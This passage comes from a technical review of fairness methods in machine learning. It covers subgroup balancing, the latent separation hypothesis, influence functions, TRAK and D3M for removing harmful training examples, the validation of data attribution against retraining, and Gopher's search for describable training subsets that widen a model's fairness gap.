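The researchers also split each dataset at random, which should give a slope of zero. When they fine-tuned the whole model, the slopes for these random splits were 0.000 for chest X-rays, 0.008 for comments and −0.010 for skin images. Slopes of about 0.01 for comments and skin images may therefore be noise. A straight-line fit also understates the effect near 0% and 100%, where the loss changed about twice as steeply as over the full range, so the first few examples from a missing group probably help that group most.

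Sex mattered for skin images and hardly at all for chest X-rays, so an attribute's name is a poor guide to whether balancing will help. The researchers checked three common assumptions about which groups gain most from a larger share:

- Groups that were rare in the original training data. This had no significant correlation with the benefit in any of the three datasets. Patients with support devices, for instance, made up less than a quarter of the X-ray data, and a larger share did not reduce their loss.
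- Groups on which the model did badly at first. These did benefit more in the comments (a correlation of 0.93) and the chest X-rays (0.52), but not in the skin images (0.06).
- Groups with an uneven split between positive and negative labels. The correlation was strong in the comments (−0.95) and insignificant in the other two datasets.

The researchers conclude that none of these explanations is reliable. That is fair, but poor initial performance may still be a useful clue, since it predicted the benefit in two of the three datasets, and the skin images had only ten groups in which to detect a pattern.

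### The latent separation hypothesis

The researchers' own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, concerns how the model represents the groups internally. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer uses these numbers to choose a label. If sick patients from two groups have similar representations, and healthy patients do too, a rule learned from one group will also work for the other. Otherwise, the model needs examples from both groups.

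They measure separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any one event S:

TV(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If a region contains 50% of one group's representations and 40% of the other's, the distance is at least 0.10. The researchers compare positives only with positives and negatives only with negatives, so that a difference in base rates does not count as separation.

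Suppose that this distance is at most ε for both labels, and that two models share the same representations but have different last layers. The researchers prove that, for either group:

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Both changes are absolute differences in balanced accuracy between the two models. If ε = 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by 0.01, no group's accuracy can change by more than 0.07.

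This follows because each model correctly identifies the sick patients whose representations fall in a certain region. The two groups' probabilities of falling there differ by at most ε, and the probability for all sick patients lies between them, so each group's probability is within ε of the overall probability. The same argument applies to healthy patients, so each group's balanced accuracy is within ε of the model's overall balanced accuracy. Since this holds for both models, a group's balanced accuracy can differ between them by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall balanced accuracies.

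The bound holds for any two last layers on the same representations, because the proof doesn't depend on how the training sets differ. Low separation guarantees that a group's share matters little, but when separation is high, the share may matter a lot or a little.

The bound is harder to apply to real data because the researchers measure the distance separately for each number in the representation and then average the results. Two groups can match on each number but differ in how the numbers combine, so the average can be lower than the true distance. In small samples, chance differences raise the average. Even random splits of the 1,000 skin images in the test set had a distance above 0.25, which makes the bound almost useless for that test set.

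In a cleaner test of the idea, the researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a small network to tell odd from even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and the representations of red and green digits were about as close as those of random groups. The distance between low digits (below 5) and high digits was 0.17, roughly twice that between red and green digits. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many were in the fine-tuning data, whereas accuracy on high digits dropped sharply as their share fell. Learning that 2 is even does not help a model classify an 8. Both pairs of groups had the same sizes, base rates and initial accuracy, so the three common assumptions could not have predicted the difference.

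Separation was also significantly correlated with sensitivity to allocation in all three real datasets when the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer. When they fine-tuned the whole model or trained it from scratch, where the theorem no longer strictly applies, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Each correlation was computed from only about five to ten attributes, so the lowest could easily be due to chance.

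To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, the researchers added a penalty to the initial training on chest X-rays that pushed the groups' representations together. Separation fell by about 13%, and the average accuracy slope for five attributes went from 0.01 to 0.00. This supports the hypothesis only weakly. The original slope was tiny, and overall accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.737, so the penalty may have removed useful information too. The distance was also still 0.87, and at that level the theorem puts no limit on the change in accuracy.

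The most practical test used two radiology foundation models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, which other developers had each trained on more than a million images. In both models, the representations differed most between groups defined by imaging attributes such as view and scanner type, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or scanner raised the average accuracy across groups, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. The researchers report a gain of about 3 percentage points for both models, but one of their figures shows 2. RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 appears to have gained 3 points, and CheXagent 2 when only its last layer was trained and 3 when some inner layers were adjusted too.

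Developers could therefore measure separation before they pay for new data, then spend the money on the attributes where it is high. Low separation doesn't prove that an attribute is irrelevant, however. The researchers point out that comparing white with non-white patients may miss differences between smaller ethnic groups.

### Which groups to balance

Balancing the data by the group that shows the gap may be the wrong choice. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) opens with a chest X-ray model that did better for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not help. Other researchers later found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model was using as signs of disease. When these researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

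Alloula and colleagues recreated this problem in chest X-rays, coloured digits, faces and comments. In their X-ray version, the model looks for fluid around the lungs, and most training images with fluid also show a pacemaker while most without fluid do not. This link holds in 95% of the images for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test data there is no link. The researchers then used resampling and group DRO with different definitions of the groups. The table shows averages over both methods and all four datasets, with the attributes named after the X-ray version:

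| Groups used for balancing | Accuracy, worse-served sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| Sex | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Pacemaker | 0.696 | 0.074 |
| Sex and label | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| Pacemaker and label | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Sex, pacemaker and label | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Balancing by sex did no better than balancing by random groups. For resampling, this follows from the design, because the training set already contained equal numbers of each sex. The experiment still shows that a gap can exist in data with equal group sizes. Although the researchers measured the gap between the sexes, balancing by pacemaker and label worked because it broke the link the model relied on. However, most of the average gap came from the digits, where it was 0.194 without balancing. It was below 0.01 in the faces and comments.

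Alloula and colleagues explain the pattern by how close each kind of balancing brings the training mix to the test mix. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Balancing by sex left the divergence at its original 0.527, balancing by pacemaker and label reduced it to 0.113, and balancing by all three attributes reduced it to zero. Across the datasets, the absolute correlation between this divergence and performance ranged from 0.73 to 0.97. Developers can rarely calculate the divergence in practice, because they would need to know which attributes matter and how common each combination will be where the model is used.

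This helps explain why balancing worked for Idrissi and colleagues even though *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* found flat slopes. Idrissi and colleagues balanced combinations of label and attribute in datasets with a strong spurious correlation, which removed the correlation. Changing the share of men and women without regard to the label does not necessarily remove anything the model relies on.

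Even when all the data comes from the right group, what it contains can matter more than how much there is. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) trained a French language model further on 30 million tokens of text from Québec and tested whether it understood regional expressions. They varied the proportions of formal text (literature, news and encyclopedia articles) and informal text (mostly online forums). The model scored 27.5 before this training, 35.7 after training on formal text alone, and 28.2 after training on informal text alone, with the three mixtures in between. Doubling the amount of an even mixture raised the score only from 33.7 to 33.8.

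Most of the benefit came from literature rather than from formal text in general, at least on this test. When Khan and colleagues replaced literature with other sources, the score fell from 33.7 to 28.3. When they replaced Wikipedia instead, the score was 33.8, even though Wikipedia made up twice as much of the original collection as literature. The best mix also depended on the measure. Of the five mixes, informal text alone gave the highest score for judging the sentiment of film reviews. All five lowered the model's score on a small reading comprehension test, from 56 to between 38 and 42.

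## Removing individual training examples

Balancing discards examples at random within a group, although some may cause far more errors than others. Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct way to measure one example's effect. Developers delete the example, retrain on the rest, and record how each group's performance changes.

Removing each example in turn and retraining takes at least one training run per example, so a dataset of 50,000 photographs would need at least 50,000 runs. In practice it would need many more, because removing a single example usually changes the results much less than changing the random seed does. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes retraining as the gold standard for checking such effects, but notes that thousands of leave-one-out runs take too much computation. Most researchers therefore use data attribution, which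 estimates the effects from far fewer trained models.

### Deriving the influence function

The influence function comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). It gives the rate at which a trained model changes when one example gets slightly more weight. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, ℓ(i, θ) for the loss on training example i, and L(θ) for the average loss over all n examples. Training finds the parameters θ* that minimise L. The derivation has four steps:

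1. Reweight the example. Add a small extra weight ε to example i, so that the new parameters θ(ε) minimise L(θ) + ε · ℓ(i, θ).
2. Write down the condition for a minimum. The gradient, or vector of slopes, is zero there: ∇L(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇ℓ(i, θ(ε)) = 0.
3. Expand around the old optimum. Let Δ = θ(ε) − θ*. For small changes, ∇L(θ(ε)) ≈ ∇L(θ*) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. The term ∇L(θ*) is zero because θ* was optimal. Dropping products of two small quantities leaves HΔ + ε · ∇ℓ(i, θ*) ≈ 0.
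4. Solve for Δ and divide by ε.

The result is:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i, θ*)

The gradient is the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move, which is farther where the loss surface is flat than where it is steeply curved. Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so deleting one means setting ε to −1/n.

To get the effect on a group, let M_g be the average loss on held-out examples from group g. By the chain rule, deleting example i has this effect:

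change in M_g ≈ (1/n) · ∇M_g(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i, θ*)

If the result is positive, removing the example raises the group's loss, so the example was helping that group. To study a gap between groups A and B, developers can replace M_g with M_A − M_B. They need a smooth measure such as the loss, because accuracy only changes when a prediction flips, so it has no useful gradient. Papers differ on the sign of the score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives positive scores to examples that support a prediction, while others give positive scores to harmful examples.

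The approximation's accuracy is easy to check for a model that is a single number, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimising half the squared error. The best fit is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. By the formula, deleting the 10 should change the fit by (4 − 10)/5 = −1.2, to 2.8, but the true new mean is 2.5. For this model, the relative error in the estimated change is 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so it would be negligible with 50,000 examples.

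The error is larger for sets of examples. Deleting both the 4 and the 10 has an estimated total effect of 0 − 1.2, which again gives an estimated mean of 2.8, but the true mean of the remaining numbers is 2. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, states the usual assumption that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of its leave-one-out effects. Adding second-order terms can correct some of the error in this sum.

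### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, curving upwards in every direction around a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions. A neural network's loss usually has many minima and many flat directions, so the Hessian may have no inverse, and developers often stop training before the loss settles. Retraining can also lead to a different minimum for reasons unrelated to the deleted example. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, note that the convexity and convergence assumptions rarely hold in modern deep learning.

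The Hessian is also too large to compute. For a network with 10 million parameters it has 100 trillion entries. Many methods therefore use an approximation built from gradients:

H ≈ GᵀG + λI

Each row of G is the gradient for one training example, and λI adds a small positive number to the diagonal so that the matrix has an inverse. Multiplying the gradients by a random matrix shortens them and makes G smaller, but loses some accuracy. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LoRIF* that even after a sixteenfold reduction, the matrix for one layer of the small language model GPT-2 could need more than 80 gigabytes. By compressing it further, they scored 3.8 million training examples for a model with 70 billion parameters.

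### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel predicts a trained model's output on one test example directly from the list of training examples. The output is usually the margin, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A margin of 0 means p is 50%, and a margin of 2 means p is about 88%. In a linear datamodel, each training example i has a fixed score τ(z)_i for test example z, and the prediction for a training set D is their sum:

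predicted margin on z = sum of τ(z)_i over all i in D

The direct way to find the scores is to train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a regression that predicts the margin from which examples each subset contained. This takes very many models, because with 50,000 training examples, every test example has 50,000 scores to estimate.

TRAK is a cheaper method that estimates the scores from gradients:

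1. Train a model.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin for every training and test example, and shorten each gradient with the same random matrix. Write g(z) for the result.
3. Compute τ(z)_i = g(z)ᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ g(i) · (1 − p_i), where the rows of G are now the shortened gradients of the training examples and p_i is the model's confidence in the correct answer for example i.
4. Repeat with other models and average the scores.

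The TRAK formula is close to the influence function. For the usual classification loss, −log p, the gradient of the loss on example i is −(1 − p_i) times the gradient of its margin. If we substitute this into the influence function and replace the group's loss with the margin on z, the minus signs cancel and we get the TRAK formula, apart from the approximations. Because of the factor 1 − p_i, an example that the model already classifies correctly with near certainty has almost no influence.

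### The D3M algorithm

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) used TRAK to find and remove the training examples that lower worst-group accuracy. Their method, Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), needs group labels for a small validation set but not for the training data.

1. Average the scores by group. The score τ(g)_i is the average of τ(z)_i over the validation examples in group g.
2. Give each group a weight proportional to exp(β · loss), using its average loss under the original model.
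3. Add up each training example's weighted group scores to get its alignment, and remove the examples with a negative alignment.
4. Retrain on the rest.

The setting β controls how much the method favours badly served groups. When β is zero, all groups count equally, and when it is very high, only the worst-served group counts. Jain and colleagues set β to 1 without tuning it.

Suppose there are two groups with losses of 1.0 and 0.2. Since exp(1.0) is 2.72 and exp(0.2) is 1.22, their weights are 0.69 and 0.31. With three training examples, the calculation is:

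| Training example | Score for group 1 | Score for group 2 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.18 |
| Second | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

The first example goes, although it helps group 2. D3M can therefore lower one group's accuracy to raise another's.

If the scores were exact and additive, removing every example with a negative alignment would maximize the weighted margin. In experiments, this rule removed slightly more examples than was best, possibly because estimation errors give many harmless examples a negative alignment.

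Jain and colleagues tested D3M on four datasets with spurious correlations. Idrissi and colleagues had used three of them: Waterbirds, the faces (CelebA-Blond) and the sentence pairs (MultiNLI). The fourth, CelebA-Age, asks whether the person in a celebrity photograph is young, in a training set where most of the old people are men and most of the young people are women. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent:

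| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Balancing by sampling | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
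| Balancing by discarding | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

Just Train Twice trains a model, then trains a second one on the same data, with the examples the first got wrong repeated. DFR keeps a trained network's inner layers and fits a new last layer on balanced validation data. DFR beat D3M only on Waterbirds, where the validation set has 133 images from the worst group, more than twice as many as the training set has.

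Accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 83.4% to 91.5% on Waterbirds and from 78.0% to 81.1% on CelebA-Age, and hardly changed on MultiNLI, so the gains did not come from making other groups much worse. The paper's appendix gives D3M's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI as 75.5% instead of 76.0%.

Comparisons with other papers are much less informative. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after ordinary training is 45.9% in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), 57.9% in these experiments, 72.6% in *Let Samples Speak* (2025), and 85.5% in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues. These results differ by up to 39.6 points, which is more than D3M's gain of 29 points. Group DRO's 72.5% on Waterbirds is well below the 87.1% that Idrissi and colleagues obtained with it, so D3M's lead over Group DRO may be partly due to the choice of network and settings.

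### What D3M removed

CelebA-Age has about 40,000 images in its majority groups, old men and young women, and 10,000 in its minority groups. Balancing them requires discarding 30,000 images. D3M needed to remove only about 10,000, and it raised worst-group accuracy more efficiently than random deletions from the majority groups. The improvement therefore depended on which images it removed, not only on the new balance between groups. But 10,000 images are a fifth of the training set, so the gap is hard to attribute to a small number of bad examples.

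To see what the harmful images had in common, Jain and colleagues combined the age labels with other annotations in the dataset, such as hair colour and eyeglasses, and averaged the alignment within each combination. Five combinations had the most negative averages:

- young people with grey hair
- young people with blond hair
- old people with a five o'clock shadow
- old people with bushy eyebrows
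- old people with sideburns

Many of the sampled images had labelling errors. The paper's example is platinum blond hair labelled as grey, which cannot have misled the model about age because the model was never trained on the hair labels. Some age labels were probably wrong too, but the paper does not give a count, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from mislabelling.

When the researchers dropped all five subpopulations and retrained, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%. This was about three fifths of D3M's gain, and people can understand and check the subpopulations' descriptions more easily than a list of 10,000 images. But old people with facial hair are mostly men, and women make up 94% of the people labelled blond in CelebA-Blond, so four of the five deletions probably removed mainly old men and young women, the two majority groups. Some of the improvement may have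 come from better balance between the groups, and the experiment had no control that removed the same number of old men and young women regardless of their hair.

### Finding the groups automatically

AUTO-D3M does not need any group labels. It assumes that the test examples in a troubled subgroup depend on different training examples from the rest. For each class it works as follows:

1. Stack the score vectors τ(z) of the validation examples into a matrix, with one row per example.
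2. Find the first principal component, the direction in which the rows vary most.
3. Project each row onto this direction and split the examples at a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the group with lower accuracy contained 35% of the class.
4. Run D3M with these two groups as if they were labelled.

On CelebA-Age, this did slightly better than D3M with real labels. The MultiNLI result depended partly on human judgment, because the researchers looked through the components and chose the one that separated sentences with negation from those without. Someone who did not already suspect negation might have chosen a different component.

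Jain and colleagues then applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many classes with no group labels. The first component separated images in ways that people could recognise, such as tench (a fish) with and without a person holding or standing near it. For D3M, the researchers described each pattern in words and sorted the validation images by hand. AUTO-D3M used its own groups. They evaluated both with hand-sorted test images:

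| Class and difficult subgroup | Ordinary training | D3M | AUTO-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf, red coat | 22.6 | 52.4 | 39.3 |
| Tench, person present | 78.1 | 86.9 | 80.0 |
| Cauliflower, not cooked | 63.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Strawberry, not on a plate | 35.6 | 51.9 | 50.5 |

Accuracy over all of ImageNet stayed within 0.3 points of its original 64.0%. Each class has only 50 test images, and each subgroup has fewer. AUTO-D3M's gain for tench is less than one image, but its gains for the other three classes are large enough to take more seriously. Removing every example with negative alignment also discarded too many images here, so the researchers used held-out data to choose how many to remove.

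### Reweighting examples for the last layer

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the problems of using influence functions with neural networks by applying them only to the last layer. With the inner layers fixed and a penalty on large weights, fitting this layer is a convex problem, so the derivation holds. The Hessian is also small enough to compute.

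The GSR method sets aside part of the training data, such as 10%, and trains the whole network on the rest. It then fits a new last layer on the held-out part and calculates each held-out example's influence on the loss of every group in a small labelled target set. It gives more weight to groups with high losses, as in D3M. GSR lowers the weights of harmful examples, raises those of helpful ones, fits the last layer again, and repeats. Because it recalculates the influences after every small change, it does not rely on a single estimate of the effect of deleting thousands of examples at once. It uses separate labelled data to choose the best round, since the example weights can overfit the target set.

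Worst-group accuracy reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA-Blond, 78.5% on MultiNLI, and 71.7% on the online comments dataset. The average was 82.5%, compared with 60.8% for ordinary training, 81.5% for DFR and 82.0% for group DRO. Accuracy over all examples fell, as it often does with such methods. When Qiao and colleagues left out the Hessian and scored examples only by how well their gradients matched those of the target set, average worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, so the inverse Hessian is worth including, at least where researchers can calculate it.

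In another test, the researchers assigned wrong class labels to up to 40% of the held-out examples to see whether the scores could detect them. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only slightly, and nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. This is better evidence that influence scores can detect bad labels than the inspection of CelebA images, because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. The same approach can estimate the effect of changing a label instead of removing the example.

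The best weights left the groups unbalanced and varied widely within each one. This variation supports D3M's premise that examples from the same group can have very different effects. But GSR scores only the held-out examples. The network learned its inner layers from the other 90% of the data, so if those layers represent a group poorly, GSR cannot identify the examples responsible.

### How well the scores predict retraining

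An attribution score is useful as an explanation only if removing the example changes the model as predicted. Researchers usually check this with the linear datamodeling score. They draw random subsets, each often containing half of the training data, and predict a model's output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its examples. Then they train models on the subsets and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

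An attribution method that predicts the effect of removing subsets of the training data may still fail to predict the effect of removing a single example. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, scores from the method in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) have a correlation of 0.49 with subset retraining but only 0.02 with leave-one-out retraining. Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that they are accurate. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that several methods correlated strongly with one another but weakly with leave-one-out retraining, even for pairs of training and test examples where retraining showed a statistically clear effect.

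Some of the disagreement comes from the retraining itself. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained models on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 40 seeds for each half. For a typical test image, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance between halves. For two language tasks the ratio was 0.19 and 0.39. If λ is this ratio and R is the number of runs per subset, then:

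measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

On CIFAR-10, the measured correlation for even perfect scores would be only 0.48 with one run per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty.

The same figures show why leave-one-out retraining is so difficult. If the effects of the 50,000 training images are additive, the variance between random halves is about 12,500 times the squared effect of one typical image. The variance from seed noise is 3.43 times that, so it would take an average over about 43,000 runs to reduce the noise to the size of that effect.

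Vary and colleagues also tested EK-FAC, a method that approximates the influence function, on GPT-2. Its scores, averaged over ten models, had a correlation of 0.46 with the results of retraining five times on each subset. Noise in that task was low, so it can account for only a small part of the gap between 0.46 and a perfect correlation.

Other methods follow the training process step by step, so they don't need to assume that it converged. Removing an example from one update shifts the parameters slightly, and each later step t multiplies the shift by (I − η_t H_t), where η_t is the learning rate and H_t is the Hessian at that step. Multiplying the initial shift by each of these factors in turn gives an estimate of the shift at the end of training.

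Deng and colleagues compared such estimates with real retraining in which they left an example out of one update and replayed all the others in the original order. They found a basic error in the standard formula. It assumes plain gradient descent, but most modern models use AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries over momentum from earlier steps. The table shows rank correlations with retraining for the standard formula and for their version, which follows AdamW:

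| Model and data | Learning rate | Standard formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Simple network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
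| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from treating each step as linear. Larger steps made this approximation worse, and the errors built up over the rest of training. For examples seen in the last few steps, the AdamW formula ranked the effects of removing them almost perfectly at every learning rate tested on the digits. Scores for examples seen early in a long run are much less reliable. These results do not apply directly to TRAK, which starts from finished models. The test is also easier than full retraining because it keeps the seed and data order the same.

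*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in small language models learning arithmetic. It used MAGIC, which calculates the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to each example's weight, through every training step. Over a full run, 45% of the scores overflowed. After a correction kept them finite, their correlation with the results of retraining was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, which could be due to chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

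Even these accurate scores applied only to one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of text blocks had almost no correlation with the old one (between −0.01 and 0.09), but the kinds of text that produced extreme scores stayed the same. Worked arithmetic examples, for instance, were more than twice as common in both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. A model trained without any of these examples solved none of the 200 test problems, whereas one trained after a random deletion of the same size solved 148. Looking only at the harmful blocks would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about this kind of data.

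D3M is less exposed to this problem because it averages TRAK scores over 100 models, each trained on half of the data, and then measures accuracy after retraining, so quirks of a single run are unlikely to explain its gains. Removing about 10,000 images together helped the worst-served group, but this does not establish that any particular image did harm.

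## Removing or altering subsets that share a description

A description such as "married men in federal jobs who work under 40 hours a week" is easier to act on than a list of 10,000 harmful images. Developers can pull up the matching records, ask whoever collected them what happened, and apply the same check to future data. With the list, they would have to look through the images, guess what they have in common, and work out how they got into the dataset. Errors also tend to be systematic, because many come from a single survey question, clinic or labelling rule.

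Descriptions may also be more stable than lists of examples. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed in their arithmetic experiments, different blocks of text had extreme scores, but they were still the same kinds of text.

### How Gopher scores a subset

Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, introduced Gopher, a system that looks for describable subsets of the training data whose removal makes a model fairer. Each description, or pattern, is one or more conditions on the recorded features, such as "gender = female and age < 45". The user chooses a fairness measure, such as the difference between two groups in the rate of positive predictions (statistical parity) or in sensitivity. The researchers call this difference the model's bias, but "gap" is clearer here because it avoids confusion with the unrelated bias that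 Chen and colleagues separate from noise and variance.

Gopher's main definitions are:

- A subset is a root cause if removing it and retraining makes the gap smaller without reversing it.
- Causal responsibility is the relative fall in the gap: (gap before − gap after) / gap before.
- Support is the share of the training records that match the pattern.
- Interestingness is responsibility divided by support, so it rewards patterns that remove a lot of the gap with few deletions.
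- Containment measures overlap. It is the share of one pattern's records that also match another pattern.

In a made-up example, a model trained on 10,000 loan records approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 0.20. Developers remove three subsets in turn and retrain each time:

| Pattern | Records | Gap after retraining | Responsibility | Support | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
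| Homeowners | 3,000 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Under 30 | 2,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Homeowners under 30 | 500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.0 |

For young homeowners, responsibility is (0.20 − 0.15)/0.20 = 0.25. Dividing that by 0.05 gives an interestingness of 5. This pattern ranks first, although removing all homeowners would shrink the gap much more.

The definition of a root cause is broad enough to include accurate records, since deleting them can also shrink a gap. Pradhan and colleagues point out that a developer could even delete all the training data. The resulting model would guess at random and have no gap, but this would not explain the original gap. Dividing by support penalises large deletions only weakly. Deleting everything has a responsibility of 1 and a support of 1, so its interestingness is 1, while one of the patterns that Gopher reported for census data scores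 only 0.8. Gopher avoids deleting everything mainly because every pattern it considers has at least one condition. It does not check how much a deletion reduces accuracy.

### Searching for patterns

The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of features, so Gopher builds them up from short ones:

1. List every single condition, such as a feature being equal to, above or below some value. Grouping numbers into ranges keeps the list short and avoids near-duplicates like "hours < 40" and "hours < 42".
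2. Drop the patterns whose support is below a threshold, which was 5% in the main experiments.
3. Merge pairs of patterns that differ in only one condition, leaving out contradictory combinations.
4. Keep a merged pattern only if it meets the support threshold and has a higher estimated responsibility than both of the patterns it came from.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new patterns survive.
6. Sort the survivors by interestingness and pick from the top, skipping any pattern that overlaps too much with one already chosen.

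Pruning by support never loses a pattern that meets the threshold, because adding a condition cannot increase the number of matching records. But the threshold also excludes patterns specific to small groups. Hispanic patients made up 3% of the intensive care data that Chen and colleagues studied, which was too few for any pattern limited to them to meet the threshold.

Pruning by responsibility is riskier because it can discard the pattern that the search's own ranking would put first. In the loan example, it would discard "homeowners under 30", which has the highest interestingness of the three patterns, because its responsibility of 0.25 is less than the 0.60 for all homeowners. Pradhan and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that longer patterns are harder to understand, so an additional condition should bring a larger effect.

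### Why individual influences do not add up

Retraining for every candidate would take too long, so Gopher estimates responsibility with influence functions. The simplest estimate adds up the influences of the records in a subset, but this works badly when the records resemble one another.

Suppose a model predicts y as a multiple of x, and its training set contains three copies of the point (1, 1) and two of the point (2, 4). The multiple that minimises the squared error is 1.73. Deleting one copy of (2, 4) lowers it by 0.16. Deleting the other copy lowers it by a further 0.57, because only copies of (1, 1) remain. An influence function estimates the effect of each deletion as if the other copy were still there, so its two estimates add up to −0.20, while the true change is −0.73.

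Such sums can still put subsets in roughly the right order. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 subsets of each of five datasets, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They made most of the subsets from similar examples, and retrained logistic regression models without each subset. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. They also constructed counterexamples, so the ranking is not guaranteed to be as good on other datasets.

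Gopher uses a correction from Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. Let p be the share of the training set that the developers remove, H the Hessian of the average loss, and H_S the average Hessian of the removed examples. For a subset S of n training examples, the estimate is:

A = 1/(1 − p) · (1/n) · H⁻¹ · (sum of ∇ℓ(i, θ*) over all i in S)

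change in θ* ≈ A + p/(1 − p) · (H⁻¹H_S − I) · A

The factor 1/(1 − p) is needed because each remaining example counts for more once the others are removed. For some models, this correction makes the estimate exact. When the model was the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, adding up influences gave a change of −1.2 for deleting the 4 and the 10. Dividing by 0.6 gives −2, the actual change.

The second term corrects for curvature. If the removed examples curve the loss more than average, the loss is flatter without them and the parameters move further. This term multiplies a sum over the subset's Hessians by a sum over its gradients, so it includes a contribution from every pair of examples, which a plain sum of influences omits. In the example with duplicate points, A is −0.33 and the second term adds −0.18, for a total of −0.51. This is closer to the true −0.73 but still too small in magnitude.

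Basu and colleagues found that, with logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by at least 15% for groups of examples from the same class. For a small neural network, neither the plain sum nor the corrected version correlated significantly with retraining.

### Altering a subset instead of removing it

Deleting a subset does not show which of its attributes mattered, so Gopher also looks for a change that shrinks the gap as much as possible when the same change is made to every record in the subset. It might add 8 hours to everyone's working week, or change their marital status from never married to divorced.

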